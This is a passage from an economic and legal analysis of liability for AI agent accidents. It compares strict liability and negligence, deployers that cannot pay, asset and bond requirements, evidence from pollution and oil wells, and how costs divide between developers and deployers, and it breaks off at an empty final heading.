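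The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits the protection from lawsuits with reviving the market, encouraging research and partly stabilising prices. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies, including the 1986 scheme, that increased the use of existing vaccines or made them more profitable. Galasso and Luo report that she found the policies led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. That figure doesn't separate the effect of liability protection from that of the other two policies.

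In the 1990s the United States also switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, even though manufacturers faced less liability by then. The compensation scheme can't explain much of this improvement, because a manufacturer pays the same tax however many injuries its vaccine causes.

Few agents resemble vaccines. A vaccine protects people who never receive it, its rare side effects are hard to prevent, and regulators test it before anyone can sell it. The agent that looks for security flaws also protects people who never use it, but most office agents have none of these three features. The useful precedent may be how Congress compensated victims without making manufacturers pay for each injury.

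Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, extends the argument to rocket launches, mobile phone towers and the internet, all of which have had some protection from liability. He argues that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits. But these examples can't show that the protection caused the technologies to succeed, and they leave out others, such as cars and medicines, that spread without such broad protection.

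### What companies say and what they do

Companies often say that fear of mistakes limits their use of AI. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy BCG in which 60 percent of chief executives said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues cite another survey, in which more than 90 percent of businesses said they wanted insurance designed for the risks of generative AI.

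The first survey provides little evidence about liability, since an error can cost a company money or embarrass it without harming a third party. Companies that slow down may also be taking more care rather than deploying fewer agents, for example by spending three more months on testing. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Decision-Making Process* (2025), 24 percent of participants named legal and regulatory issues as a barrier to using AI, but that category is also broader than liability.

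Some companies may be holding back on AI because it hasn't earned them much. A PwC survey of chief executives found that only one in eight had seen AI both cut costs and raise revenue (The National, 2026). Fortune reports that in an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in early 2025, only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. Executives disappointed with their results might prefer to give caution as the reason for the delay.

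Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, so adoption was still very fast even if executives were slowing it. Nearly all the executives in the BCG survey also expected agents to bring measurable returns in 2026.

Individuals behave in much the same way. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that even serious errors did not noticeably change how people used AI if they felt it had made them more capable. One business owner kept using a chatbot after it promised her a presentation and nearly embarrassed her in front of investors. But these errors mostly hurt the users themselves, and a company that had to pay strangers $10 million might react differently.

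Weil thinks people exaggerate the danger to innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, he argues, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. He compares this to making factories pay for pollution even when their products are useful. The worked example partly supports him, since 75 of the 90 agents stay in use and their deployers still earn $562,500 a year. But the case against strict liability concerns the other 15, and large profits on the best agents don't show that those 15 were worthless.

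A clear rule could also persuade more companies to use agents. An interviewee in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) described a project that failed because the parties "could not agree who was liable if algorithm failed". Ball quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that companies can't deploy AI until a human takes responsibility for covering its losses. Weil adds that strict liability would spare companies from learning a different standard of care in each state. States could still differ on which losses count and how large the damages are.

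Suppose 90 companies would run agents under negligence, but a third of them hold back because they can't predict what a court would call reasonable care, leaving only 60 agents. If strict liability removed that doubt, the number would rise to 75, so the stricter rule would make agents more common. A clear negligence standard, such as an official list of precautions, would bring the number back to 90. Whether that is better than strict liability depends, as before, on how much the last 15 agents do for people who never pay for them.

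## What happens when the deployer cannot pay?

Every company in the worked example so far could pay $10 million after an accident, but many real deployers could not. A start-up with a few months' cash would go bankrupt, and the shop whose systems its agent had wrecked would bear most of the loss. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it may cause. Strict liability encourages care by making companies expect to pay for harm, so it gives judgment-proof companies a weaker reason to be careful. It can also help them take work from rivals that could pay.

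### A deployer with $2.5 million

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm it could cause, h, acts as if the harm were only A. Under strict liability it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, whereas the best choice for society minimises x + p(x)h. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility can ignore nearly all of that damage when it decides whether to build the plant and how well to train the operators.

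Suppose each of the 100 companies in the worked example owns $2.5 million and has at most one accident a year. Under strict liability, a company that takes no care has a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything, which costs it $2,500 a year on average. Spending $2,000 on care cuts the chance to 0.03 percent and the expected loss to $750, for a total of $2,750. Taking no care is $250 cheaper, so the company takes none. It runs its agent if the agent is worth more than $2,500, so 87 or 88 agents run and cause about $875,000 of expected harm a year.

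Under negligence, a company that takes care owes nothing for the harm its agents do. Spending $2,000 on care therefore removes all $2,500 of its expected liability, compared with $1,750 under strict liability, so the company takes care. Ninety agents run and do $270,000 of harm.

Society gains $540,000 a year under negligence and about $109,000 under strict liability. The shops are also better off under negligence, even though careful deployers pay them nothing. The shops' uncompensated losses are $270,000 a year under negligence and about $656,000 under strict liability, where a shop that loses $10 million recovers $2.5 million.

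The results change with the companies' wealth.

| Assets of each company | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No care, 95 agents, $950,000 of harm | No care, 95 agents, $950,000 of harm |
| $2.5 million | No care, 87 or 88 agents, $875,000 of harm | Care, 90 agents, $270,000 of harm |
| $5 million | Care, 82 or 83 agents, $247,500 of harm | Care, 90 agents, $270,000 of harm |
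| $10 million | Care, 75 agents, $225,000 of harm | Care, 90 agents, $270,000 of harm |

Under strict liability, care is worth paying for when 0.001A exceeds $2,000 + 0.0003A, where A is the company's assets, so the company must own more than about $2.86 million. Under negligence, 0.001A must only exceed $2,000, so the threshold falls to $2 million. A company with $5 million therefore takes as much care under either rule as one that could pay the full $10 million, though it is a little too willing to run an agent.

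The choice between strict liability and negligence changes how careful a company is only if it owns between $2 million and $2.86 million. This narrow range would be wider if precautions worked less well. With the weaker precaution from the third section, which costs $2,000 and cuts the risk from 0.1 to 0.07 percent, a company needs about $6.7 million before it takes care under strict liability, but still only $2 million under negligence. If a precaution removed almost all the risk, the two thresholds would be nearly the same.

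Negligence also has this advantage only if courts can tell who took care. Companies that can pay in full take care as long as victims can prove carelessness in more than 20 percent of the accidents it causes. For a company with $2.5 million, that share must exceed 80 percent. The burden of proof therefore strongly affects whether poorer deployers take care. If deployers had to prove their own care after every accident, the same company would take care as long as careful deployers could do so more than a third of the time. Ramakrishnan's bolder malfunction doctrine would require this proof after a clear malfunction.

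Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn argues in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) that strict liability leads to more care than negligence does when care costs money. In his later survey, Shavell agrees that spending money makes a difference, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. But the effect is tiny when accidents are rare. In the example, it makes $2,000 of care 60 cents cheaper for a strictly liable company, which is far too little to change its decision.

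### A standard that is too expensive to meet

Ramakrishnan argues that the judgment-proof problem is a reason to apply negligence to AI developers. In his example, a developer with $5 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. It can choose one of three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss |
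|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The last column follows from Ramakrishnan's figures but isn't in his article. A strictly liable developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme, depending on how closely it expects courts' findings to follow the reductions in risk.

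He is right about the advanced programme. If courts required it, the developer would comply, because complying would cost $50 million and keeping the basic programme would lead to an expected loss of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. It would comply only if it had about $30 billion. So when a company can't pay for the harm, a strict standard of care may achieve less than a moderate one, unless juries give some credit for partial efforts.

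Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. This may be true at a large developer, but a small deployer may have no lawyers on staff, so an official list of precautions would probably help it more.

### Undercutting careful rivals

Suppose the 100 companies hire contractors who compete on price to run the agents. Under strict liability, a contractor with $10 million takes care and has to charge $5,000 a year per agent to cover its care and expected damages. A contractor with $2.5 million takes no care and can charge $2,500. The customers don't pay for the harm, so they choose the cheaper contractor.

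The solvent contractors then lose all of the work. There are 87 or 88 careless agents doing $875,000 of harm, instead of 75 careful ones doing $225,000. A few poor contractors would be enough to cause this, because each can run dozens of agents and still has only $2.5 million to lose. A second accident in the same year costs the contractor nothing. Strict liability has made agents neither safer nor much scarcer, and it has driven out the companies that would have compensated the victims.

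Negligence would reduce the problem but not solve it. Both contractors would take care and charge $2,000, so the one with $2.5 million would have no advantage. A contractor with only $1 million would still take no care and charge $1,000, undercutting careful rivals by $1,000, compared with $4,000 under strict liability.

Real contractors may have more to lose than the money they have in the bank. In Shavell's formula, A should include everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, such as future profits. If a start-up has $2.5 million in the bank but its owners could sell it for $20 million, they have a strong reason to take care. If the same start-up is about to run out of money and has no buyer, they have almost nothing to lose. Customers may also pay more for a careful contractor if a careless agent could damage their own data. But this protects strangers only when the same precautions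 protect both customers and strangers. For example, backing up the customer's database doesn't help a shop whose website the agent is overloading.

### Start-ups, subsidiaries and people at home

Many companies building AI products are venture-backed start-ups. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that a shortage of assets caps how much a company can lose, and that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence makes this worse, because a founder who underestimates the chance of an accident also underestimates the chance of losing the company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, is mainly concerned with the largest developers, but the argument applies at least as well to small deployers.

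AI legal services, which help people write complaints, negotiate settlements and bring small claims, are a current example. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) call them a classic judgment-proof problem because the providers are often early-stage companies that have limited funds but can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one fault can lead to many claims. If a system gave 1,000 users the wrong deadline and each lost $10,000, the provider would owe $10 million.

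Most of these victims are customers, and many providers limit what customers can claim. According to Amir and colleagues, the terms of service often contain broad waivers and describe the product as "legal information" or "self-help", even when it effectively gives advice. Many users also turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, which makes it hard for them to sue. So providers may have little reason to take care even when they can pay. A waiver doesn't bind the landlord or airline on the other side of a dispute, who may have to pay a lawyer to respond to precedents the system invented. These third parties would benefit from strict liability only if the provider could pay.

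Large companies can also arrange to be unable to pay. Suppose a retailer with $100 million moves its price-collecting agents into a subsidiary with $2.5 million. If courts treat the two companies as separate, the retailer's expected cost per agent under strict liability falls from $5,000 to $2,500, and the subsidiary stops taking care. Under negligence, the retailer would gain nothing from the move, because care would cost it $2,000 either way.

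Individuals are a harder case. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on a computer at home. In the worked example, someone with $50,000 who did this without precautions would have an expected liability of only $50 a year, so neither strict liability nor negligence would give them a financial reason to spend $2,000 on care. Many such agents will do less dangerous work than the ones in the example, but an agent can have access to other people's systems even if its owner has little money.

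Victims may also be unable to find a deployer who can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had treated injurers who can't pay and injurers who can't be found as the same problem. The effect on care can be the same, since a deployer that pays a quarter of the harm after every accident behaves like one that pays all of it after a quarter of accidents. But the remedies differ. If victims can trace only one accident in four, courts can restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm, provided the deployer can pay. Larger awards give no further incentive to someone who couldn't have paid the original one. For such people, Shavell suggests criminal penalties, though these are expensive to impose and would be hard to justify for an honest mistake.

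### What polluters did

The best evidence on companies that can't pay comes from pollution. Under Superfund, an American law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites even if they were not careless. Cleaning up a site costs $43 million on average. Some companies have gone bankrupt with claims of more than $2 billion against them, and the government recovered only a fraction of that money.

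According to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. That could reflect more care or less activity. Companies can also respond by moving dangerous work to other firms. Ringleb and Wiggins, who studied small firms in hazardous industries, argued in 1990 that the risk of very large claims leads companies to split off parts of their business. That would leave the dangerous work with firms that have fewer assets.

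Akey and Appel's own study separates care from activity. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the cases in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable merely for being able to control the subsidiary. Others already used a narrower test, so the ruling changed little for plants in their regions. Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants before and after the ruling, using government records of each chemical that each plant released. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

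In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to other plants. They also cut measures to reduce pollution in production, such as modifying equipment, by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The changes were largest at subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts.

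This is good evidence that owners' liability influences care, because the study compares plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. It doesn't show how strict liability compares with negligence, since the ruling changed who had to pay, not whether fault mattered. The lack of any change in output may be specific to this kind of pollution. Akey and Appel note that the costs of cleaning it up and preventing it are often fixed, so they don't affect the cost of producing one more unit. An agent's expected harm usually rises with the number of tasks it performs, so protecting the parent companies of AI deployers from liability could well increase the number of agents too.

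Akey and Appel acknowledge that some studies have found that companies close to bankruptcy take greater risks, while others have not. Such companies may avoid risk because their managers want to keep their jobs or because lenders restrict what they can do. But a small AI deployer with no bank loan has fewer people watching it.

### What happened to small oil producers

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the price on each producer's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. The law made it harder for small producers to leave their costs to the public by going bankrupt.

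*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the state's records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms substantially improved their environmental results and produced less. An earlier version of the paper reported that about 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The rest was not replaced, but much of it was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

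In the worked example's terms, some of the $2.5 million contractors left and the $10 million contractors took over most of their customers. The law therefore made production safer and slightly scarcer. Part of the safety improvement came from safer producers replacing dangerous ones. Because the law required insurance as well as money, its effects don't show what a minimum asset rule would have achieved by itself.

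Even after this improvement, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business, by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). An unplugged well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. One reason for the backlog is that Texas hasn't updated its financial requirements for operators. Plugging a well there costs $20,000 to $40,000, but the required bonds date from the early 1990s and are far too small, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*.

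Producers have also continued to pass wells to companies with less money. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked sales of American wells. They found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold, and especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. This suggests that some buyers were worth more to the sellers because those buyers could avoid the cost of plugging. If small firms were simply better at running old wells, production should have held up better after a sale.

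The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells and nearly a million that still produce, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000.

The owner of an oil well knows that it will need plugging after it stops earning money, and can sell it before then. A serious accident with an AI agent is rare and comes without warning, while the agent is still earning money, so a deployer can't sell the agent to someone poorer just before an accident. But it can recognise in advance which tasks are most dangerous and give those to a contractor with few assets. The evidence from Texas suggests that some deployers would do this.

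### Minimum assets

The most direct remedy is to bar companies from running dangerous agents unless they own a minimum amount of assets. Suppose half of the 100 companies own $10 million and half own $2.5 million, and each company runs its own agent under strict liability. A $10 million minimum would exclude the poorer half. That would prevent $437,500 of expected harm a year but shut down about 44 agents that earn their owners $492,000 a year. Agents would become safer and scarcer, and society would be about $55,000 a year worse off.

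The result is very different when contractors run the agents. The same minimum excludes contractors with $2.5 million in assets, and most of their customers move to solvent contractors, as happened with most of the oil production in Texas. Seventy-five careful agents replace 87 or 88 careless ones, and society gains about $453,000 a year. So a minimum asset rule works best where a richer company can take over the work. It does more damage when a small business needs an agent inside its own systems and can't easily hand the job to someone else.

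A minimum of $10 million is also higher than necessary. If the poorer half of the companies owned $3 million each, they would take care under strict liability. They would run about 43 agents and add $276,000 a year to society's gain, and a $10 million minimum would lose all of that gain. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) proves that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A company that could pay for nearly all of the harm behaves almost as well as one that could pay for all of it, so excluding it prevents very little bad behaviour and loses some useful activity.

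Shavell also argues that such rules tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a company's own customers and understand the risk, because they can avoid a dangerous seller or pay it less. This is a reason not to demand large reserves from a firm like PocketOS to protect the car-rental companies that buy its software, provided those companies understand the risk. The argument applies less well to AI legal services, because many of their users can't judge the advice.

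### Bonds

A company could meet a minimum asset rule when it applies for permission and then pay the money to its owners. A bond prevents this because the company must deposit money before it starts, or pay a guarantor to promise it, and victims can claim from that fund. In the worked example, a $3 million deposit would be enough to make a strictly liable company take care.

Requiring a cash deposit excludes companies that have enough assets but not enough spare cash. A profitable firm with $3 million in equipment would pass an asset test but be unable to raise the deposit. Guarantors can help such a firm, but they will probably turn away new companies whose agents have no track record. That would favour established firms, including some that take no more care than the newcomers.

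The size of the bond also has to match the danger. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compares bonds with the cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 American states and finds them too small to cover the average cost in 11. It recommends varying the amount with a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater. A bond for AI agents could likewise depend on what the agent can reach. An agent that only reads public web pages would need a small bond or none, while one that can delete records on other companies' servers would need a large one. A flat amount would keep out many harmless agents and still be too small for the most dangerous ones.

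### Making owners and customers pay

If the retailer in the earlier example had to pay for its subsidiary's accidents, moving the agents into a subsidiary would no longer save it money. Its expected cost would return to $5,000 per agent, and the retailer would make the subsidiary take care. Akey and Appel's study suggests that real parent companies respond this way. Making parent companies liable doesn't exclude anyone who could pay, but it does nothing about an independent start-up with no rich parent.

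A legislature could extend liability to a start-up's investors. That would be a much bigger change, because limited liability lets people own small stakes in many companies without supervising all of them. This benefit matters less for a parent company, which usually supervises its subsidiaries anyway. Venture capital funds fall in between. If they had to pay for accidents, they would probably check start-ups' precautions more closely, but they would also finance fewer start-ups that run dangerous agents. This would affect founders with their own money less than founders without any.

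The law can also make customers responsible for the contractors they hire. In his survey, Shavell gives the example of a large contractor that makes a small subcontractor use a safety device because the large contractor would have to pay for the subcontractor's accidents. If a marketing firm had to pay for harm by the contractor that runs its price-collecting agent, the firm would count any damages the contractor couldn't pay as part of the contractor's price. The contractor could then no longer win the work just because it was too poor to pay damages. A poor contractor could still compete by showing customers that it takes care, so this remedy excludes fewer small firms than a minimum asset rule does.

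When the contractor cannot pay, making the customer liable works only if the customer has money and can influence the contractor. Many customers will know less about AI agents than their contractors do. Each additional defendant also adds legal costs, and Shavell thinks it would be pointless to make a homeowner pay for an accident caused by a truck on its way to deliver a parcel. Lenders who are liable will charge small companies more for loans, which leaves those companies with less money to lose and so slightly less reason to take care.

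### Paying before the accident

Shavell also considers charging companies for expected harm in advance. A company that could never pay $10 million after an accident may well be able to pay a few thousand dollars a year. In the worked example, the state could charge $10,000 for an agent run without care and $3,000 for one run with it. A company with $2.5 million would then choose care, because its total cost would be $5,000 instead of $10,000, and it would run an agent only if the agent was worth more than $5,000. The state would have to use the money to compensate victims in place of liability, so that the company didn't pay twice.

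This charge would restore the best result, with 75 agents and $225,000 of expected harm. It would exclude only companies that couldn't raise $5,000 a year for a worthwhile agent. But the state would have to know how dangerous each agent was and whether its deployer was taking care. A compulsory insurance premium could have the same effect as the charge if insurers could learn these things.

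## Should the bill go to the deployer or the developer?

When a deployer can't pay, the company that built its agent often can. The developer can also take precautions that no deployer can. Strict deployer liability could make developer liability unnecessary if deployers paid extra for safer agents, but many deployers can't tell which agent is safer or negotiate the terms on which they buy it. That is a good reason to let victims claim from the developer too, as long as deployers don't then become careless.

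### Who can prevent what

Only the developer can train the model and build safeguards into it. PocketOS could not have retrained its agent to stop and ask when login details didn't match. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent or repair one they find. Some safeguards also work better when they are built into the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that if a model can reproduce sensitive data from its training, one change to the model is more reliable than separate filters at every company that builds on it.

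Only the deployer can decide what the agent works on, which accounts it can use and who watches it. Developers often can't foresee these choices. For example, neither Anthropic nor the firm behind Cursor could have removed PocketOS's stray token.

Human approval depends on both companies. The developer has to make the agent pause before a dangerous step and explain it clearly, and the deployer has to supply someone who reads and understands the explanation. Herbosch argues that an agent does less harm for the same hours of supervision if it explains itself. He also cautions that people pay less attention when they get too many warnings, so a developer whose agent asks permission for everything can ruin the deployer's supervision.

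The two companies also know different things. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use an agent but may not know about weaknesses that companies further up the supply chain have found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) infers from Shavell's work that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it will probably invest too little in reducing it. In its example, an employee who approves an agent's last step gets the blame, while the designer of the faulty memory that misled the agent does not.

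### A $500 fix

Suppose the developer in the worked example can make its agent double-check any command that might damage someone else's system. The check costs $500 a year per deployment and halves the chance of an accident, so a careful deployer's expected harm falls from $3,000 to $1,500.

The fix is worth $1,500 a year to a strictly liable deployer, which would therefore pay $500 for it. Under negligence, a careful deployer owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so the fix is worth nothing to it unless courts decide that a careful deployer would have bought the safer agent. Herbosch suggests that a doctor may be negligent for using an AI tool that outperforms human doctors but is out of date and worse than other available tools.

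| Rule | Care and fix per agent | Agents running | Expected harm a year | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2,000, no fix | 90 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| Negligence, if courts expect deployers to buy the fix | $2,500 | 87 or 88 | $131,000 | $634,000 |
| Strict liability, if deployers can't get the fix | $2,000, no fix | 75 | $225,000 | $562,500 |
| Strict liability, if they can | $2,500 | 80 | $120,000 | $640,000 |

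Strict deployer liability leads to safer agents, and more of them, when the fix is on sale than when it isn't, even though the developer owes victims nothing. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) reached a similar conclusion for products in general. They found that making a manufacturer liable for harm done by its product's users is undesirable if the users can pay for that harm.

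### Where the chain breaks

This result depends on deployers knowing what they are buying. A careful deployer has an accident about once in 3,300 years without the fix and once in 6,700 years with it, so it can't learn from experience which agent it has. A developer that skips the fix can claim to have made it and charge $500 less than an honest rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that cheap, reckless work will drive out carefully checked work in this way when liability is weak. Even an accident may not reveal whether the developer made the fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risk isn't public.

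A guarantee could solve this. If the developer promised to reimburse its customers' damages, it would expect to pay $1,500 a year per careful customer with the fix and $3,000 without it. A developer that had really made the fix could therefore charge less for the guarantee. But a fully reimbursed deployer would save nothing by spending $2,000 on its own care, so the guarantee would have to exclude careless customers, and the developer would have to find out who they were.

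Standard contracts do nearly the opposite. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Limitation of Liability Cap* that Anthropic's commercial terms exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits or data, and cap total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It lists clauses of this type for 285 of the 352 platforms it covers. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays its developer $6,000 a year could recover at most $6,000 after a $10 million accident. At a 0.03 percent risk, the developer's expected liability is $1.80 a year. The fix would cost the developer $500 and reduce that liability by 90 cents.

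Developers do sometimes agree to cover claims by third parties. Under the same Anthropic terms, the company and its customers protect each other against certain intellectual-property claims, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Customers might one day get similar protection against claims over damage caused by agents, but a small firm lacks the bargaining power to insist on it.

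Having few suppliers makes that worse, but the developer still has a reason to make the fix. Even with no competitors, it would profit from selling a fix that costs it $500 for up to $1,500, if customers could recognise the fix. But it could also refuse to negotiate. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that software providers have sometimes passed risk management to users who lack the control to do it. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, make the broader point that contracts allocate risk badly when one side knows much more than the other or when bargaining is expensive.

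Many developers also sell much the same model to everyone. If only some deployers are strictly liable and able to pay damages, the others won't value the fix. If fewer than a third of all deployers value it at $1,500, adding it to every copy would cost more than it is worth to all of them combined. So a country that adopts strict deployer liability on its own may change little about a model sold worldwide.

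*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar risk in a model where one company creates a general-purpose AI, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two bargain beforehand over how to split the revenue. Weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rules at all, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The paper studies minimum standards, so it doesn't show that liability would backfire in the same way, but it does show that pressure on the company nearest the customer may not push the developer to make its AI safer.

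### Checking that helps other deployers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also models how much deployers spend on checking their agents' work. Each deployer adds checks until the next one costs more than θ(1 − τ)Ls, where θ is the share of society's loss that the deployer bears, 1 − τ measures how far agents stray from what people want, L is the amount of work agents do, and s is the extra share of that work that one more check makes verifiable. The amount of checking is best for society when θ is 1, so that deployers bear the whole loss. If θ is a quarter, and the cost of each further check rises steadily from zero, deployers do a quarter of that amount.

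Strict liability raises θ, but probably not to 1, because one deployer's checking also produces tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that others use for free. A developer can collect more of that benefit, since what it learns from one customer's accident can make the agent safer for thousands of others. This is an argument for giving developers some of the bill even where every deployer could pay. However, the model is purely theoretical and contains no estimate of θ's current size.

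### Herbosch's answer

Herbosch first considers people who are harmed by an agent they chose to use. If they know the risks, they can leave risky tasks to someone else or buy a better agent, so the law can leave the loss with them. But buyers can't be fully informed about systems as complex as self-driving cars, so for those he favours strict developer liability, reduced when the user was careless.

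He would make the developer and the deployer bear all the losses of unaware victims, such as the patient and the cyclist, because these victims can't protect themselves. The exception is where large external benefits justify spreading some of the cost across society. He writes that strict liability is "necessary" to give both companies the right incentives.

But a page later he rejects strict liability for deployers in favour of a duty of care that rises with what they know. Victims could still claim from both the developer and the deployer, but the owner of a self-driving car would face a lower standard than a doctor who uses a simple scan-reading tool and is fully informed about its limits. Developers would then have a reason to inform their customers, because informed customers take on more of the responsibility.

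The two conclusions are compatible if the developer pays damages whenever the deployer was careful and so isn't liable. In the worked example, the developer would make the $500 fix and raise its price by $2,000 to cover the fix and $1,500 of expected damages. Deployers would spend another $2,000 on care to avoid being negligent, so each agent would cost them $4,000 and they would run 80. This is the best result in the table above, and every victim is compensated.

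But Herbosch excuses the developer when the harm comes from the deployer's informed and voluntary decision. Suppose the developer explains the remaining risk, and the deployer spends $2,000 on care, the most that makes economic sense, but the agent still wrecks a shop's systems. The developer can argue that the deployer made an informed choice, and the deployer can argue that it took reasonable care. If both defences succeed, the shop bears the whole $10 million, though it had no more control over the agent than the cyclist had over the car.

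Herbosch would presumably reply that such a well-informed deployer should come close to being strictly liable. Yet he accepts that negligence law doesn't require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, and concedes that this limit can undermine his aim of giving deployers more responsibility. Keeping the limit leaves some unaware victims with nothing, while dropping it makes informed deployers effectively strictly liable. His own premise about victims suggests a simpler rule, in which a warning affects how the deployer and developer divide the bill but not whether the victim gets paid.

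Tying the deployer's duty to its knowledge also creates some bad incentives. A developer could issue excessive warnings to shift responsibility to its customers, and a deployer could try to stay ignorant. Herbosch sees the first danger in a case where Tesla blamed a driver's carelessness for an accident with a semi-autonomous car. He argues that the law shouldn't encourage developers to design systems that highlight users' mistakes instead of preventing harm.

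Li and colleagues propose a similar division for different reasons. They would make developers strictly liable for risks that were predictable given the science of the time, because developers know most about the design, can usually pay and can spread losses through prices. Companies that decide when and how to use a system would be liable only for fault, unless the use was extremely dangerous. That exception resembles Vietnam's focus on high-risk systems. It also addresses a weakness in Herbosch's approach, which is that a developer that charges every customer the same price can't discourage the most dangerous uses.

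In the earlier example with safer and more dangerous agents, if we ignore the fix, strictly liable deployers ran 85 percent of the safer group and 65 percent of the more dangerous one. If a strictly liable developer charged the same price for agents in both groups, 75 percent of each would run. The total would still be 75 agents, but expected harm would rise from $205,000 to $225,000 a year.

### Control and money

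*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) proposes choosing who pays by two practical criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the resources to remedy it. A court or legislature would look at who had information such as safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical skill and money. Kolt prefers this to asking who was most at fault, because everyone involved could blame the agent's autonomy.

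The bill could go to whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply or to whoever can pay for it. A large bank that runs an agent it built itself meets both criteria. But when a start-up with $2.5 million causes an accident by giving a big developer's agent too much access, the start-up could have prevented it most cheaply, and only the developer can pay for it.

Hay and Spier would make the user pay first and the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. In an earlier version of the article (Hay and Spier, 2003), they concluded that if only users are liable and they can't pay, users take too little care, products have too few safety features and people use the products too much. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the start-up would pay $2.5 million after an accident and the developer $7.5 million.

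Whether start-ups take care depends on whether the developer can tell careful ones from careless ones. Leaving the fix aside, the developer expects to pay $2,250 a year for a careful start-up and $7,500 for a careless one. If it can tell them apart and charges each its own expected cost, a careful start-up pays $5,000 in all and a careless one $10,000. All the start-ups then take care, and 75 agents run. If the developer can't tell them apart, a start-up that takes care spends $2,000 to save $1,750, so none does. The developer must then charge everyone $7,500, and only 50 agents run, doing $500,000 of harm. Agents become scarcer but no safer, though society still gains $250,000 a year, compared with about $109,000 when only the start-ups are liable.

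Developers can probably see more of how customers use their product than most manufacturers can, because many agents run on the developer's servers. They could make approval of dangerous commands compulsory, or charge customers more for switching it off. Hay and Spier warn that their rule distorts the quantity sold when customers' willingness to pay is related to how much harm they cause. That could easily be true of agents, since a customer may value an agent most when it can do a lot without supervision.

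Kolt also sees a risk in expecting more of specialised agents than of general ones, as the law of agency might suggest. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building agents for, say, medicine or law, and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

### Sharing the bill

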